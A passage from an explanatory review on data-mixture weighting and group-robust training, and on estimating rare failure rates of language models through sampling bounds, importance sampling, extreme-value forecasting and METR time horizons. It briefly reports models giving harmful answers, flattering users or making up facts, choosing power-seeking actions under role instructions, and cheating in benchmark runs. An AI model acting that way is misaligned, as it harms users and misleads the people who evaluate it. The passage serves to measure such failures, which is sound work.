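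Other methods change the mixture during training. *RegMix-D* (2026) uses the current loss to predict how each domain will respond next, and reports lower validation loss than RegMix and better results across 13 tasks. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, kept the worst-group approach but changed the rule for updating the domain weights. They continued the pretraining of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and compared their rule with one like DoReMi's. Average accuracy on 11 tasks was 49.9 per cent with their rule and 48.9 per cent with the other, and about two thirds of the difference came from a single task. They call the trial illustrative and don't report the worst domain's loss, so the trial can't show whether their rule lowered that loss, which is the aim of group DRO.

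### Languages whose losses can't be compared

Speech recognition provides a more direct test, because researchers can check the error rate of the worst language. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained models on sets of six languages, most with one hour of recordings per language. The standard loss, called CTC, is based on the total probability of all the ways to align a transcript with a recording. It tends to be higher for longer recordings, even when the transcript has few errors. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it extra weight even though it was among the languages the models recognised best.

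In 7 of 14 settings, group DRO made the worst language worse than ordinary training did, and it raised the average error in all 14. Bartelds and colleagues made two changes. They compared languages on batches with equal total durations, and they slowed the growth of weights that were already large:

$$\lambda_g \leftarrow \lambda_g\, e^{\eta L_g/(\lambda_g + \alpha)}$$

The weights are then rescaled to add up to one. When $\alpha$ is large, this behaves like group DRO with a smaller step size. When $\alpha$ is near zero, the weights settle in proportion to the losses. In the earlier example, poetry would get 76 per cent of the weight, which is still too much, but code would get 24 per cent and no longer be ignored.

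CTC-DRO gave a lower error for the worst language than ordinary training or group DRO in every setting. With one model and all the available data, the character error rate for Cantonese was 66.9 per cent after ordinary training, 105.4 per cent after group DRO and 48.1 per cent after CTC-DRO. (The rate can exceed 100 per cent because inserted characters count as errors.) The largest relative reduction in worst-language error was 47.1 per cent. For both robust methods, Bartelds and colleagues chose the checkpoint that most helped the worst language on development data, which gave these methods a small advantage. Even so, group DRO did worse than ordinary training on Cantonese. CTC-DRO's error rate of 48.1 per cent is still too high for most purposes.

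Tokenisers cause a similar problem in language models. Suppose a model's loss is 0.5 nats per byte on English, at 4.7 bytes per token, and 0.8 nats per byte on a rarer language, at 2 bytes per token. The losses per token are 2.35 and 1.60, so group DRO would give English more weight even though the model predicts each byte of the other language less well. Comparing losses per byte avoids this error but doesn't correct for differences in irreducible loss or in how many bytes a script needs.

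### Weighting text or adding more of it

Multiplying a domain's loss by five and sampling the domain five times as often change the average gradient in the same way, apart from its overall scale. But large weights make individual steps noisier. If a domain rarely appears in a batch, a weight of 1,000 produces many steps with no signal from that domain and then a very large gradient. Oren and colleagues limited the weight of each topic for this reason. When Sagawa and colleagues gave groups equal influence, they changed the sampling rather than the loss because an earlier study had found that more effective. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) instead weights the loss of each domain. It reports better performance on later tasks, but cautions against reading this as evidence of improved safety or fairness.

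Sampling a small domain more often soon means repeating it. If a domain has one billion tokens and a training run uses a trillion, giving the domain a 5 per cent share requires 50 passes through it. Mayee Chen and colleagues cite a finding that up to four passes do negligible harm, which would limit the share to 0.4 per cent. Giving the domain's loss a higher weight avoids the repetition, but the model still has only one billion tokens to learn from.

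UniMax, a method for multilingual corpora, divides the training budget among languages as evenly as a limit on repetition allows. Suppose three languages have 1, 10 and 1,000 billion tokens, the budget is 300 billion tokens, and the limit is four passes over each language's data. The smallest language gets 4 billion tokens, the next gets 40 billion, and the largest gets the remaining 256 billion. Mayee Chen and colleagues compared six earlier mixing methods with their own, and none of the six limited repetition. Adding a limit changed the proposed mixture considerably but did not reduce performance.

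Developers can also reword rare material, often with the help of a language model. This raises a fact's share of the corpus without repeating the same text, which matters if models need a minimum share to learn a fact, as the biography experiments suggested. Short restatements helped greatly in those experiments, but biographies are an easy case because their facts fit a fixed template. A model that has learned little about a rare field may introduce errors when it rewrites a text, and many restatements would then repeat those errors. Restatement also can't supply a fact, such as a birthday, that no document mentions.

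### What group weights leave out

Improving performance on one group can reduce it on others. Small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues added a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7. In the experiment with reviews and news, a robust objective raised perplexity by about 2 points when the training data contained only reviews and there was no rare group. Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often each group occurs in use and how much errors on it matter.

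All these methods also need groups to be defined before training starts. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, list as open questions what counts as a domain and whether human-drawn divisions match those that matter for training. Software can form groups automatically, for example from a model's mistakes, but Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, point out that a few outlier groups can then make the worst-group objective useless. A group of garbled pages, for instance, would have the highest loss however the model was trained. Averaging over the worst several groups reduces this risk, but it also gives less weight to a failure in any one of them.

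Dividing the corpus more finely can require more compute and more data. The method in *Olmix* uses about three small training runs per domain, which means 195 runs for 64 domains and 30,000 for 10,000. Soma and colleagues prove that even in simpler, convex problems, the number of samples that group DRO needs can grow in proportion to the number of groups, whatever algorithm is used.

Within each group, the objective is still an average, so a low loss on legal texts guarantees almost nothing about a type of contract that makes up a thousandth of them. Oren and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their results. Topic CVaR gave higher probabilities than the ordinary model to typical review sentences about food and service. The ordinary model did better on a sentence about an accident in which the reviewer's girlfriend hurt her leg. Such a sentence is unusual in a review and more closely resembles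 news text.

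## Estimating rare failures by direct testing

To measure a failure rate, a developer has to choose a set of inputs, run the model on them and judge what it writes. The loss on held-out text can't replace this test, whichever objective the model was trained on, because it scores text that someone else wrote rather than the model's own responses to users. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.2 to the reference answer to a question about a drug's dose, which is a loss of 1.61 nats. The model never gets the question wrong if the other 80 per cent of its probability goes to rewordings of the same dose, but it is wrong four times in five if that 80 per cent goes to other doses.

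### What a clean test record shows

If each of $n$ independent tests fails with probability $r$, the chance that none fails is $(1-r)^n$. This falls to 5 per cent when $r$ is about $3/n$, because $\ln 20$ is about 3. So if all $n$ tests pass, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 passing tests, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean a thousand failures a day for a service that handles a million daily requests. Lowering this bound to one in a million takes three million passing tests.

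Estimates are also imprecise when testing finds only a few failures. Ten failures in 10,000 tests are compatible with any rate from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. Sampling cannot distinguish between rates far below $1/n$. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the result is almost always zero whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. They add that such rare failures can still matter because a model may process far more inputs in use than in training, and people may search for the inputs that cause them.

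The limit of $3/n$ also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. If a kind of request makes up one in 10,000 inputs, there is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 random tests include none, so the model could fail on every such request without the tests showing it. Asking ten questions 300 times each would also give 3,000 results, but they would provide little evidence about other questions.

Conversely, asking many questions once each can miss failures that appear in only some of a model's answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 requests that the models should have refused. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer when each model gave a single answer, always choosing the most probable token, and when it gave 10,000 random samples.

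| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes matter more as the number of samples grows. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes, so the figures in the last column may be too high.

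### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling can estimate much smaller probabilities. Instead of drawing inputs from the distribution of interest, $p$, it draws them from another distribution, $q$, under which failures are more common, and corrects for the difference:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]\right]$$

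The last factor is 1 if the model fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model fails on 40 per cent of inputs that contain a certain word, and the word occurs in one input in a million. If a tester puts the word in half of 1,000 inputs, the model will fail on about 200 of them. Each failure counts as $10^{-6}/0.5 = 0.000002$, so the estimate is $200 \times 0.000002 / 1{,}000$, which is the correct rate of four in ten million. But if another rare word also causes failures and the tester doesn't know about it, the estimate will almost certainly be too low.

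Wu and Hilton tested methods of this kind on small transformers with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as Spanish words or Python code, and the rare event was that a chosen token became the model's top prediction. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

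Two of the methods used importance sampling. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately, while the other changed whole inputs step by step, so it could account for how tokens interact. Both beat the methods that did not search for inputs, and the step-by-step method did better on the larger models.

The best of the other methods split the network's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. It combined the first part from any sample with the second part from any other, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling. Its advantage is that it needs no example of the failure. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash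 by treating the output as random.

Wu and Hilton measured accuracy by the ratio between the true and estimated probabilities, because squared error, like the Brier score, hardly penalises mistakes about rare events. However, before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which a developer looking for an unknown failure would not have. The test was also much simpler than real use, with independent input tokens and a single output token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with trained transformers. It applies standard methods for sampling rare events to activations rather than text, because text is discrete and the methods are hard to apply to it directly.

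Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. For each request, they sampled from a modified version of the model that produces the unwanted behaviour more often, then weighted each answer by how much more or less probable it was under the original model. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 95 per cent chance of containing no failure that rare.

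The method also worked for estimating how often models gave flattery or made-up facts in answer to harmless questions, and it helped most where these were rarest. But this test used only 20 questions for each behaviour. The comparison on harmful requests left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't establish that the method is accurate when the rate of harmful answers is far below one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights.

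A model's failure rate on one wording of a request may be a poor predictor of its rate on another. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimated probability went from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

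### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A developer also needs to know about requests that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each request in a test set, then extrapolate from the highest values. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in random samples, suggests under certain conditions that

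$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C n^{-k}$$

for large $n$, where $C$ and $k$ are constants. The left side has the same form as a loss in nats. Suppose it is 9.2 for the riskiest request in 100, a probability of 0.01 per cent, and 4.6 for the riskiest in 1,000, a probability of 1 per cent. It has halved with a tenfold increase in requests. If it keeps doing so, it will be 2.3 for the riskiest in 10,000, a probability of 10 per cent, and 1.15 for the riskiest in 100,000, a probability of 32 per cent.

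Jones and colleagues fitted this curve to the ten highest probabilities in test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared its forecasts with results on much larger sets. In most of their misuse tests, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, or of a key word in it, because this takes much less computation than sampling many answers. They also tested whether instructions describing different jobs and personalities would lead a model to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of only the highest. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

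| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful text | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of instructions causing a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten of the result 72 per cent of the time, but their average error was 1.7, so some of the others must have been far off. The first-row forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, and were right about whether it would exceed one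 half 75 per cent of the time.

Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single request is very risky, because small probabilities add up over many requests.

The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test set. Jones and colleagues used synthetic requests and did not test the effect of changes in user behaviour. Their simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets, so the results don't show that the curve holds for billions of requests. If the model always fails on a separate kind of request that makes up one in a million, the ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary requests will probably contain no sign of it.

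Angell and colleagues combined a forecast of this type with their own estimates, which cover harmful answers in any wording. They used 30 per cent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst results on the rest, and the predictions were close. This was an easier test, because the held-out part was only a little over twice as large as the part used for prediction, and the random split would have put wordings of nearly every original request in both parts.

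### Success half the time and four times in five

Averages can also hide unreliability on ordinary tasks. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert and fits a curve to a model's success rate as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the task lengths at which the curve reaches 50 and 80 per cent. For GPT-5, these were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to a forum thread that quotes METR's results, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Raising the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent thus cut the task length by a factor of 5.5. If the same curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5 would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about half a minute or less. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent figure, because it would require many more very short tasks and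 a few broken ones could distort it.

A model with a 50 per cent success rate may still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts could help with the mixed group but would probably do little for the tasks it always failed. METR runs each task only six times, so these results are weak evidence that GPT-5 would always succeed or always fail on a given task. Six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent.

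The tests became too easy to measure newer models precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent, and calls any measurement above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable. Cheating also makes the results less reliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs initially scored as successes. It also notes that METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no 80 per cent horizon. METR finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, which suggests that the ratio between them has not been shrinking.

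METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests include tasks that are more open-ended and much longer. One task asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that figure is a 50 per cent horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the model would still fail half of such tasks.

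Success rates also vary widely within a single workplace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. In a breakdown by type of work, the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code to run finished models.

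### Whether lower pretraining loss means fewer rare failures

To find out how pretraining loss affects rare failures, researchers would need to pretrain several models to different losses, give them all the same later training, and measure how often each fails. None of the rare-failure studies above does this. Wu and Hilton compared models of different sizes to test how well the estimation methods worked, and Jones and colleagues included two base models for a similar purpose. The five models tested by Angell and colleagues differ in both pretraining and later training, so the large differences in their failure rates can't be attributed to either.

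In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, pretraining loss predicted accuracy after reinforcement learning. But the experiments measured how often models solved puzzles, not how often a mostly reliable model failed.

Reliably distinguishing a failure rate of one in 10,000 from one in 20,000 by plain sampling takes about 470,000 tests per model. If the reduction reported by Angell and colleagues applied here, the same comparison would take roughly 24,000 to 47,000 tests.
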